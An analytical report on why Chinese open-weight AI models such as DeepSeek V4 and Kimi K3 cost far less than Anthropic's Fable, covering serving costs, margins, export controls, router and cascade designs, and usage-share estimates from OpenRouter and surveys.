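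Competition among hosts has lowered some prices. In July, DeepSeek charged 28 cents per million tokens for its smaller V4-Flash, while the cheapest outside host charged 18 cents, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. But prices for V4-Pro in November were well above the lowest measured costs. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026), a guide by the host DeepInfra, compares the eight sellers that Artificial Analysis tracks. Six of them, including DeepSeek at peak hours, charged the same price for output, $3.96. DeepInfra charged $2.60, the lowest price apart from DeepSeek's off-peak rate of $1.98. Most hosts seem to have copied DeepSeek's price instead of basing theirs on their own costs.

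Few hosts could sell K3 for much less than Moonshot does. Openzeka, a distributor of Nvidia hardware, tested the model on a server with eight B300 chips. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) uses the results to calculate that, at a typical rental price of $8.99 per chip per hour, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost about $17.70. Moonshot charges $18 for the same amount, which leaves a host that rents its chips almost no profit. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company that owns its chips pays about $2.26 an hour for each, which would lower the cost to roughly $4.50. K3's low price therefore doesn't require Moonshot to sell at a loss.

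### Dividing the gap between Fable and DeepSeek

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what Fable costs to serve, but gross margins allow a rough estimate. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of delivering the product, which for an AI lab is mostly serving cost. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek's gross margin was 82.9 per cent on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic expected 63 per cent across all its sales for the full year. Both figures come from The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, which relays a report by The Information.

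The table applies these margins to the July output prices. The last column assumes a 90 per cent margin for Fable, since a flagship may have a higher margin than the company's average, which includes subscriptions and cheaper models.

| Per million output tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Fable at 63% margin | Fable at 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.87 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Serving cost | $0.15 | $18.50 | $5.00 |
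| Left for research, other costs and profit | $0.72 | $31.50 | $45.00 |

On these assumptions, Fable costs at least 30 times as much to serve as V4-Pro, but the difference in serving cost accounts for only 10 to 37 per cent of the $49 price gap. Most of the gap is money Anthropic has left after serving the model, and little of that is profit. Anthropic expected an operating profit of about 5 per cent of sales in the second quarter, or $2.50 out of $50. Most of the rest goes to research, training and other overheads.

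The estimate for Fable is rough. A commenter on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that a company might have to charge $10 to $25 per million output tokens for a big closed model to avoid losing money on requests with a million tokens of context. Shorter requests cost much less to serve, so the margin on Fable probably varies widely between customers.

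DeepSeek's margin is a larger share of its price than Anthropic's. This contradicts a common explanation for cheap Chinese models, reported by Gordon, that Chinese companies accept thin margins to win customers and establish their models as a standard. Analysts quoted in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) likewise described the discounts of June 2026 as a land grab. The timing of DeepSeek's price cut in May fits that account, because the company was then seeking outside investment for the first time (Caixin, *DeepSeek cuts flagship AI model prices by 75% as funding round looms*, 2026). A low price can attract users and still be several times the serving cost.

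DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that API prices should be set so that sales earn back the cost of the equipment within ten months, according to Zhou. Equipment that lasts about five years would then earn six times its cost, which implies a gross margin of about 83 per cent if equipment is the only cost. This is almost the same as the margin DeepSeek reportedly made. Liang thought this return was enough and saw no need to charge the price that would maximise profit. However, the rule leaves out research and salaries, so a model can meet it while the company loses money.

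### Power, chips and export controls

Gordon also reports that electricity is cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States. This has little effect on token prices. Shan and colleagues put a B200 chip's power demand at 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 22 cents an hour, about an eighth of the $1.73 that SemiAnalysis estimates for owning and running the chip. If electricity cost half as much, a token would cost about 6 per cent less to produce. With a gross margin of 82.9 per cent, electricity and all other direct costs together come to only 17 per cent of the price, although an unnamed insider told Global Times (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026) that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity. China's plentiful power matters more for how quickly companies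 can build data centres.

Chinese chips could lower costs further, but there is little evidence that they do. George Chen of the consultancy Asia Group told Gordon that the price of one Nvidia chip buys ten from Huawei or another Chinese maker. Under the serving-cost formula, this saves money only if each Chinese chip produces more than a tenth as many tokens as an Nvidia chip, and Chen gave no figure for output. Powering and housing ten chips instead of one would offset part of any saving. DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's chips in mind. It tested a method of overlapping computation and communication on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which made ordinary workloads 50 to 73 per cent faster.

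The low prices do not require Chinese electricity or Chinese chips. In November, the American companies DigitalOcean, Baseten and DeepInfra sold V4-Pro for no more than DeepSeek's own peak price without using either.

American export controls have kept the best Nvidia chips out of China since 2022, but their effect is harder to measure. Gordon and The Economist both suggest that the shortage forced Chinese labs to get more out of weaker hardware, and the designs of V4 and K3 are consistent with that. But American labs also pay heavily for chips, so they too have a strong reason to use them efficiently. And when demand exceeds what the available chips can serve, prices rise, as they did for DeepSeek's customers in August.

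### The copying dispute

American officials and companies say Chinese labs can charge less because they saved on research by copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a standard technique. DeepSeek used it on its own models when it trained specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then combined their skills in V4. The dispute is about labs that collect a competitor's outputs without permission.

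In late July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to build K3 by "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods, AP (2026) reported. Anthropic has made similar accusations against several Chinese labs. According to 陈 (2026), in *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点*, a feature on the Chinese site Tencent News, Beijing calls such charges "groundless" and the companies also deny them. The press accounts give no technical evidence that would settle the matter. The timing leaves some doubt about Fable in particular, because export controls had taken it offline for more than two weeks shortly before K3's launch.

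If the accusations are true, distillation reduces what a lab must spend to reach a given quality, and therefore how much money it needs from investors or customers. It can't explain the low serving costs, because it doesn't make a chip produce more tokens. The accusations matter most for K3, whose quality made it a challenger to Fable. If Chinese labs do depend on the outputs of American models, stricter controls on access could raise their research costs or put them further behind, but hosts could keep serving the models already released at the same cost.

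### Whether the prices can last

DeepSeek's sales don't yet pay for its research. In the first seven months of 2026, it had revenue of about 475 million yuan ($71 million) and a net loss of about 715 million yuan. To break even at the same volume, it would have had to charge about 2.5 times as much. V4-Pro's output would then have cost about $2.18 in July, still only a twenty-third of Fable's price. Investors' money explains part of DeepSeek's low price, but most of the gap would remain without it.

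The final training run was probably a small part of the loss. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to roughly 10 trillion trillion operations for this run. If each chip performed a million billion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the run would have cost a little over $5 million. Experiments, later stages of training, staff and free services must account for much of the rest.

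MiniMax, another listed Chinese lab, is in a weaker position and does have thin margins. Its gross margin was 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, and it spent 2.5 times its revenue on research, according to *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Without more customers or lower costs, it would have to charge about 3.3 times as much to cover the costs of serving its models and research.

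Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, AP reports. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* reports that Z.ai's revenue from its API and open platform rose more than 27-fold in the first half of 2026, and Huxiu puts its annualised revenue from selling access to its models at about $1.6 billion in August. Z.ai had also raised more than 30 billion yuan, around $4.5 billion, from its stock-market listing and a later share sale.

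These companies could cover their research costs by selling more rather than raising prices. The cost of developing a model doesn't depend on how many tokens the lab sells, so each additional sale at a high gross margin reduces the loss. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was $450 million in July and $1 billion in September. If DeepSeek's costs had stayed at the level of early 2026, sales at the September pace would have made it profitable. But it was seeking another 50 billion yuan from investors, and a new generation of models will probably cost more than the last.

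Part of the growth came from higher prices. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's August price increase made V4-Pro's output 4.5 times as expensive in yuan at peak hours and 2.25 times as expensive at other times. Stored input became twelve times as expensive at peak hours. DeepSeek had warned customers a week earlier, amid growing demand. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes a wider move among Chinese developers towards higher prices and paid commercial licences.

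After the rise, DeepSeek cut prices again on 10 September, when it released V4.1 Flash, according to *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The new model needs a quarter as much fast memory for its cache as the previous generation, Zhou reports. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of a million tokens of agent work on B300 chips at 0.4 cents with V4.1 Flash and 1.1 cents with V4-Pro. DeepSeek could lower its prices because its costs had fallen, but it kept the surcharge for peak hours, when its chips are busiest.

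A shortage of chips is the more likely cause of further price increases. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September, estimates that China invests only 15 to 20 per cent as much as America in AI infrastructure because chips and finance are limited. Rhodium expects Chinese investment to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), as domestic chip production grows and more Nvidia H200 chips arrive. New American restrictions could interrupt that supply. Until capacity catches up, a lab without enough chips to serve its customers has to raise prices or turn people away, as Moonshot did when it suspended new subscriptions to K3.

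The money for expansion could also run short. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American technology companies have covered a similar shortfall by selling bonds, but the Chinese firms rely on bank loans and share sales. Rhodium concludes that their expansion probably depends on the stock market. A fall in share prices would most endanger labs like MiniMax, which charge customers little more than it costs to serve them.

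Moonshot is trying to collect more of the money other companies earn from its work. DeepSeek's licence lets cloud companies sell V4 without sharing the revenue. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence and, according to the Tencent News feature, has negotiated with cloud companies for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from the model. At Moonshot's list price, a million input tokens and a million output tokens sell for $18 in total, of which a host would owe Moonshot up to $5.40 and keep as little as $12.60. That is less than the $17.70 it costs to rent the chips in Openzeka's test, but well above the cost to a cloud company that owns them. The terms favour large cloud companies and make deep discounts on K3 less likely.

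DeepSeek can't take V4-Pro off the market because its weights are already public. Any host can keep selling the model at a price that covers hardware and electricity, even if DeepSeek raises its own prices or runs out of money. The Economist reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign downloads of future models. Such limits would matter little to customers content with V4-Pro, but those who want each new generation to stay close to Fable depend on somebody continuing to pay for Chinese research.

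## How firms mix cheap and expensive models

A firm can buy both Fable and V4-Pro and use each where it is worth the money. The simplest way is to let employees pick. *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, used GLM-5.2 to manage his calendar, documents and email before he switched to Kimi K3 for many daily tasks. Larger users write software that divides the work between models automatically, and how the software divides it determines how much of their spending still goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

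Most published savings figures come from the firms themselves or from companies that sell them tools. Firms also have more reason to announce a successful experiment than a failed one.

### What a mix costs

If a firm splits its output between two models, its average price is:

Blended price = cheap model's share of tokens × its price + expensive model's share of tokens × its price

Suppose a firm uses V4-Pro for 80 per cent of its output, at July's price of 87 cents per million tokens, and Fable for the other 20 per cent, at $50. The blended price is 0.8 × $0.87 + 0.2 × $50, or $10.70, about 79 per cent less than using Fable for everything. Anthropic's sales on this work fall by 80 per cent, but it still collects $10 of every $10.70 the firm spends.

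The cheap model's exact price matters little. Even if DeepSeek gave V4-Pro away, the saving would rise only to 80 per cent. The blended price is $13.52 with GLM-5.2 as the cheap model and $22 with Kimi K3, which is still a saving of 56 per cent. The cheap model doesn't have to be Chinese. At autumn prices, the same split costs $9.58 with V4-Pro outside peak hours and $8.40 with OpenAI's Luna.

The formula uses shares of tokens, but firms tend to count requests, and hard requests often use more tokens. If Fable gets a fifth of the requests but writes five times as much for each, it produces 56 per cent of the output. The blended price is then $28.16 and the saving is only 44 per cent. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one and receives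 2 per cent of requests. If all requests are the same length, the bill falls to about a seventeenth of what it would be with the expensive model alone. If the hard ones are 100 times as long, it falls only to about two-thirds.

### Routers

A router is a program that sits between a firm's software and the models. It estimates how difficult each request is and forwards it to the cheapest model likely to do it well enough. The estimate can come from fixed rules, such as sending all calendar entries to the cheap model, or from a small model trained for the purpose. The firm sets how difficult a request must be to go to the expensive model.

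Much of the research on trained routers builds on RouteLLM, which a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024. The group trained a router on people's votes between pairs of answers, so that it could predict whether the stronger model's answer would win. In some tests the router cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality. Researchers now test routers on larger sets of models. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) includes 13 leading models from eight providers, chosen to differ widely in cost and ability.

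Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, uses a router for its developers' requests. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that the company had halved its AI spending while using more tokens than ever, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*. Armstrong's post was more cautious than that headline. EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* quotes him as saying that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting" to GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7. Developers could still choose other models, and the new defaults were one of five measures to limit AI spending.

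Much of the saving could have come from caching. Coinbase raised its cache hit rate, roughly the share of input that it buys at the lower price for stored text, from 5 to 60 per cent. With the usual discount of about 90 per cent, this cuts the average price of input by 52 per cent. Agents read far more than they write, so Coinbase might have nearly halved its bill without using Chinese models.

Stored input also makes it costly to switch models in the middle of a job. Armstrong wrote that Coinbase's router takes "cache hits and model pricing" into account, as The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs* reported. Suppose an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of stored input and its next step requires 2,000 tokens of output. At autumn prices, that step costs 12 cents on Fable, with 4 cents for the stored input and 8 cents for the output. Switching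 to V4-Pro would cost more. It has no stored copy, so the input would be charged at the full price of 13 cents outside peak hours, plus less than half a cent for the output.

Switching to V4-Pro for that one step therefore costs slightly more than staying with Fable. If V4-Pro also does the following steps, each costs less than a cent, so the switch soon saves money. The worst case is a router that keeps moving the job back and forth, because if Fable's stored copy has expired when the job returns, reading the material again costs $1.60.

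A router also has to predict accurately which requests the cheap model will get wrong. In another of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, the cheap model answers 90 per cent of requests correctly and the expensive one 99 per cent, and the firm wants 98 per cent overall. A router that can't predict the cheap model's failures has to send 89 per cent of requests to the expensive model. At a price ratio of 25 to 1, the firm saves only about 11 per cent. A router that could predict every failure would send 10 per cent to the expensive model and save 86 per cent.

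Routers in experiments fall well short of that ideal. *HAPS* (2026) compares several of them on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different documents, using one model with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. When the researchers weighted cost four times as heavily as performance, most routers scored about 35 out of 100, roughly the same as the weaker model alone. The paper's own router scored almost 42. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines the opposite mistake, choosing the strong model when a cheaper one would do.

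A model with high average quality can still fail badly on some types of request. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 99 per cent of the time but gets every question about one kind of drug interaction wrong. A firm that looked only at the average could send it all the work. They suggest setting a minimum quality for each type of request, or always using the expensive model for sensitive ones, which reduces the saving.

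### Cascades

In a cascade, the cheap model answers each request first and a checker scores the answer. If the score is too low, the request goes to a more expensive model. The firm doesn't have to predict how hard a request is, because it decides after seeing an answer. FrugalGPT, which three Stanford researchers published in 2023, established the method for language models. They trained a small model as the checker and reported that their cascade matched GPT-4, then the leading model, at up to 98 per cent lower cost.

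When the cheap model fails, the firm pays for both attempts. A cascade therefore saves money only if:

Cost of cheap attempt + cost of checking < share of cheap answers accepted × cost of expensive attempt

In July, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of 4 cents for V4-Pro and $2.75 for Fable. If checking were free, a cascade that tried V4-Pro first and used Fable only for the tasks V4-Pro failed would save money as long as V4-Pro completed more than about 1.5 per cent of the tasks. If an employee on $60 an hour spent a minute checking each of V4-Pro's answers, V4-Pro would have to complete at least 38 per cent.

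Where the checker can't run tests, as it can on code, it may accept a wrong answer that looks convincing. A target for overall quality gives little protection, because a small drop in accuracy can multiply the number of errors. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that if the expensive model is right 99 per cent of the time, a firm that accepts 95 per cent of that accuracy increases its error rate almost sixfold, from 1 per cent to 5.95 per cent.

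### Planners and workers

Firms can divide the work differently on large projects. An expensive model, the planner, breaks the project into small tasks and writes instructions for each. Cheaper models, the workers, carry them out. Cursor, which makes programming software, tested this arrangement by rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program. Constantin used the project as evidence for her argument but described it as building a web browser. The costs come from the SQLite rebuild, not the browser, which was an earlier Cursor experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January.

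Lin describes the test for Cursor in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents had to rewrite SQLite in another language from its 835-page manual, without its source code or internet access. Cursor then tested the result on millions of database queries with known answers. Lin reports the lowest and highest costs among the four main configurations, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the other two from Cursor's chart.

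| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

All four main configurations eventually passed every query. Cursor graded the Opus-only and Fable-only runs informally, so their costs are less comparable. Cursor had an interest in the result because it makes Composer and its new owner, SpaceX, makes Grok.

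In the cheapest run, the Composer workers cost $411. Opus cost the remaining $928, about two-thirds of the bill, although Opus handled only a small fraction of the tokens. Even so, Anthropic earned 82 per cent less than it would have from the Opus-only run.

Most of the gap between $1,339 and $10,565 came from using fewer tokens rather than paying less for each one. The Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the 14.7 billion in the GPT-5.5 run. The mix cost an average of 52 cents per million tokens, compared with 72 cents for GPT-5.5, so with equal numbers of tokens it would have saved only about 28 per cent. The Decoder, which reported the token counts, attributes the difference between the two runs' worker costs almost entirely to price, but price seems to explain much less of the difference in the whole project's cost. Cursor ran each setup only once, so the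 saving in tokens might not happen again.

The Fable and Composer run shows how much the plan can affect the total cost. Fable costs about twice as much per token as Opus but wrote a shorter plan, so planning cost slightly less. The workers then used several times as many tokens to carry it out, and the whole project cost two-thirds more. The software that coordinates the agents matters too. With an older version, Grok's agents produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, and Cursor had to stop the run. With the new version, they produced fewer than a thousand in four hours.

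Telnyx, an American communications company, uses a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Constantin reports that it runs 1,400 agents on Z.ai's models and uses Fable for planning. The company put the cost of pay-per-use access at "like 100 grand per day". It has the unusual advantage of owning the chips on which it runs GLM-5.2, as it explains in its announcement of the model. It also sells access to GLM-5.2, so it benefits from publicity for the model.

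DoorDash, the food-delivery company, splits the review of new code between a scout model, which explores the code first, and a reviewer model, which reports the problems. It tested combinations of models on 105 cases, giving serious problems more weight than minor ones. Its existing pair, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as scout and Opus 4.8 as reviewer, caught 53.6 per cent of the weighted problems. GPT-5.5 without a scout caught 30.7 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as scout with Fable 5 as reviewer caught the most.

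DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that a Moonshot model gave "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Sataua, 2026, *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*). A post about the company's use of K2.6 prompted two House committee chairmen to ask for documents (Tolomia, 2026). In the test, however, a single model without a scout cost much less than any pair, but it found fewer problems. The Chinese model would take over work from Sonnet, a mid-range model, while the reviewing, which requires more judgement, would stay with Anthropic.

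Anthropic itself promotes this way of dividing work between models. Its *Working at the frontier* describes a team at Cursor that combines Fable with faster, lighter models for routine work.

A mix may also save less than choosing a cheaper model. On a test of programming tasks on the website of the Kotlin programming language, a combination of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Luna solved 69.7 per cent of tasks at 35 cents each in November 2026. Opus alone solved 75.3 per cent at 84 cents, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 alone solved 68 per cent at 22 cents. The combination took 82 steps per task, compared with 24 for Opus and 13 for Sonnet, and the extra steps offset some of its price advantage.

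### An expensive adviser on call

In a planner-worker system, the expensive model works on every project. A firm can use it less by putting a cheap model in charge and having it call the expensive model for advice only on steps it is unsure about. No separate router decides when to make that call, so the arrangement fails if the cheap model doesn't detect its own mistakes.

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, tested the idea with Fireworks, which hosts and fine-tunes open-weight models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of work. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, without fine-tuning, worked through 100 legal tasks and could call Anthropic's Opus 4.7. It called Opus 0.83 times per task on average, mostly while checking its work. A task passed only if the result met every criterion legal experts had set.

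The last column below adds an invented cost of $100 for a lawyer to read each draft, and assumes the firm discards failed drafts and tries again.

| Setup | Passed, out of 100 | Model cost | Model cost per pass | Cost per pass with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 | $782 |
| GLM-5.1 with Opus on call | 18 | $368 | $20 | $576 |
| GLM-5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10 | $843 |
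| Fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 | 15 | $84 | $6 | $672 |

A difference of four tasks out of 100 could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish that GLM-5.1 with an adviser is better than Opus. The difference in model cost is much clearer. Adding the adviser raised GLM-5.1's cost by about $246, part of which paid for GLM-5.1's own extra steps, so Anthropic received at most about a quarter of what the firm would have paid for Opus alone. When the cost of the lawyer's reading is included, GLM-5.1 alone is the most expensive choice because it produces the most failed drafts.

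### Products built on Chinese weights

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for a task can stop using an American model for that task altogether. Harvey did this with GLM-5.2 for a product that extracts information from up to 10,000 documents and arranges it in a table. Harvey found that the fine-tuned model gave better answers and citations than the strongest alternatives it tested, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. In the test with Fireworks, GLM-5.1 called a more expensive model for help, but Harvey doesn't describe the fine-tuned model as doing so.

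Such a narrow task suits fine-tuning, because the model performs it many times and the company can define a good result precisely. Harvey has also begun to train models for broader work. Its Tenet model, based on Kimi K3, passed almost twice as many tasks in Harvey's legal test as the original K3. Training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. At the costs in the previous section, that comes to roughly $500,000 for a large cloud company that owns its chips, or $1.9 million at a typical rental price. Expert-written examples and staff cost extra, so a firm needs a lot of similar work to recover the investment.

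Cursor's Composer 2.5, the worker model in the SQLite test, is the same kind of product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor trained it from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. Composer costs $2.50 per million output tokens. Cursor customers who choose it use a model of Chinese origin without buying from a Chinese company, so their use may not appear in counts of Chinese models' sales.

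Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for some of its services. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to SlashGear's *China's Open-Source AI Models Might Be Outpacing American Companies In Cost*. He added that Airbnb seldom used OpenAI's latest models in production because it had faster and cheaper ones. Qwen is one of 13 AI models at the company, according to Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*, and Congress has since questioned Airbnb and Cursor about their use of Chinese models. Chesky made his remarks in 2025, so the rising AI costs of spring 2026 can't explain the choice. OpenAI may have lost little existing business at Airbnb, but it missed the growth in Airbnb's use of AI.

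Other large firms report similar savings with open models, which may or may not be Chinese. Pinterest says each transaction costs less than 8 per cent of what it would with a comparable closed model, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The company fine-tunes the models on its own data and finds that they also perform better for its purposes. The same article reports that AT&T saved 56 per cent by replacing Claude with open models.

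Lindy, a start-up whose AI assistants manage email and calendars, moved all its work from Anthropic to DeepSeek's V4. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, ahead of the salaries of more than two dozen employees. He said V4 cost a tenth as much and had saved millions of dollars. A full switch hurts Anthropic more than a partial one because it loses the difficult requests as well as the easy ones. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Sataua that companies were more often trying other models for particular tasks than replacing American ones outright.

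### Long tasks and the cost of checking

Small differences in reliability grow over a long task. If a model completes each step correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it finishes a 50-step task 78 per cent of the time. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes the same task 36 per cent of the time. A firm that tests the two models on single steps would see a difference of only 1.5 percentage points.

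Harvey's results show a large gap between doing most of a task correctly and finishing it without a mistake. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that an earlier model the firm fine-tuned from GLM-5.1 met 91.3 per cent of the individual criteria but passed only 12.6 per cent of tasks in full. A typical task has about 50 criteria, so if the model's mistakes were spread at random, it would have passed only about 1 per cent of such tasks. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in certain tasks, a pattern that a good router or checker could detect.

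Checking during the work can stop mistakes from accumulating. In Cursor's SQLite project, separate agents reviewed the workers' output. Some saw the whole record of a worker's steps and others saw only the finished code, so that they would miss different things. Lin thinks the reviews are worth the money because each costs much less than the work it covers.

On smaller jobs, however, turning off an expensive model's review of its own work can save about as much as switching to a cheap model. Insight Tech APAC (2026) had several models build the same software feature and recorded the cost of each accepted version. Opus 5 cost $39.70 when the programming tool made it review its own work and $14.49 without that review, and both versions passed the final check at the first attempt. Kimi K3 cost $15.32 in Moonshot's own tool. Turning off the review also cut Fable 5's cost from $39.44 to $24.89,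 but Fable 5 then needed a second attempt to pass.

In ordinary business use, people often check the models' work. The Decoder cites a late-2025 study in which 68 per cent of agents completed at most ten steps before a person intervened. This limits how far errors can spread, but a cheap model's mistakes still take up employees' time. Comment.io, the start-up whose chief executive expected American prices to rise, stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI for this reason. Jon Gordner told NPR that a cheaper model wouldn't be worth it if his team spent two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes.

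## How much work and money has moved

Coinbase, Lindy and Harvey have each moved work to Chinese models, but a few examples don't show how common such moves are. Broader estimates of Chinese models' share among American firms range from about 6 per cent of businesses to more than 60 per cent of tokens. Neither figure measures spending, which matters most to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

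The highest figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. OpenRouter passes each request to the model's maker or to a hosting company. It charges the seller's price plus a commission, which was 5.5 per cent in November 2025, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Because OpenRouter handles both open and closed models, it can compare their use directly, which neither Anthropic nor a host of open models can do from its own records.

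Gordon reported that Chinese models processed 57 per cent of the tokens American firms used on OpenRouter in one week of July 2026. Fortune (2026) later reported a record 58 per cent by the middle of that month. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports the same record, but also a brief rise to 63 per cent in the first week of July, so the 58 per cent may be an average over several weeks. Wallstreetcn also reports that the Chinese share had tripled since mid-January and passed the American share in March.

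CNBC's figures for business customers on the same platform are lower. Park (2026) reports that CNBC found a share for Chinese models of 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025, at least 30 per cent in every week from 8 February 2026, and 46 per cent at the peak. That peak is 17 points below the 63 per cent figure for mid-July. CNBC published its figures on 7 July, but a few days' growth can hardly explain so large a gap. The two counts probably define business customers differently.

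Access, as well as price, contributed to the increase. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* links it to the US export controls that briefly cut some users off from Anthropic's best models in June. A firm that lost access to Claude, or feared losing it, had a reason to try a model it could download and keep.

OpenRouter's autumn figures cover customers worldwide. The table combines three weekly reports: Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) for September, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) for October, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) for November.

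| Week in 2026 | All models, trillion tokens | Leading Chinese models | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 |

The last two columns for the November week cover only the nine most used models, six of them Chinese and three American. Within that group, the Chinese models handled almost six times as many tokens as the American ones. Another 80 trillion tokens went to other models, and the report doesn't divide those by country. The Chinese share of all tokens was therefore at least 53 per cent, and the American share at least 9 per cent.

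Changes in the list of leading models also distort the weekly growth rates. Chu reports that in the October week, Chinese use rose by 51 per cent while the platform's total rose by less than 4 per cent. Most likely, a Chinese model entered the list, which added its existing users to the count. Much of the Chinese total comes from one cheap product, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Two versions of it processed 38 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter in November.

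Bloomberg Intelligence later gave a Chinese share of 68 per cent. That would be a further rise from July's 57 or 58 per cent only if it also counted only American firms. It is closer to the figures for all of OpenRouter's customers. Fortune put Chinese models at more than 60 per cent of the platform's traffic in August. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts open-weight models at 69.1 per cent of the tokens he could classify, but that category includes American and European open-weight models and excludes closed Chinese ones.

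OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Its data leave out purchases made directly from model makers or through cloud companies, and subscriptions such as ChatGPT. Asplund of Sacra estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) that OpenRouter's annualised revenue reached $140 million in July. If all of that was commission at 5.5 per cent, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through the platform. Anthropic alone expected annualised revenue of $50 billion by the end of that month.

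OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. Nagle and Yue point out that people who choose a marketplace built for comparing models are probably more willing than others to try open ones. Large firms that worry about security tend to sign contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. A 57 per cent share on OpenRouter is good evidence that developers will switch when it is easy, but the share across all American firms is almost certainly much lower.

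### What companies report

Surveys can include companies that never use OpenRouter. The market research firm IDC surveyed 260 decision-makers at large American companies. Of these, 47 per cent said their company used Chinese models for at least one purpose, and about one in five said it used them extensively. If the sample was random, the margin of error on the 47 per cent figure would be about six points either way.

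The survey measures how many companies use Chinese models, but not how much they use them. A bank that has Qwen translate a few documents counts towards the 47 per cent the same as a software company that runs most of its agents on DeepSeek. The share using the models "extensively", one in five, is a better guide to lost business, although respondents may interpret the word differently. Some may also not know which models their company uses.

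The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. They collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, and concluded that the models were already widely used but that much of the use was hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. The committees want the government to support American alternatives, so they have a reason to emphasise how far Chinese models have spread, but their point about tracking is sound, as Cursor's Composer illustrates. If a downloaded copy replaces Claude, Anthropic loses a sale, but the switch doesn't show up in any Chinese company's accounts or any marketplace's token count.

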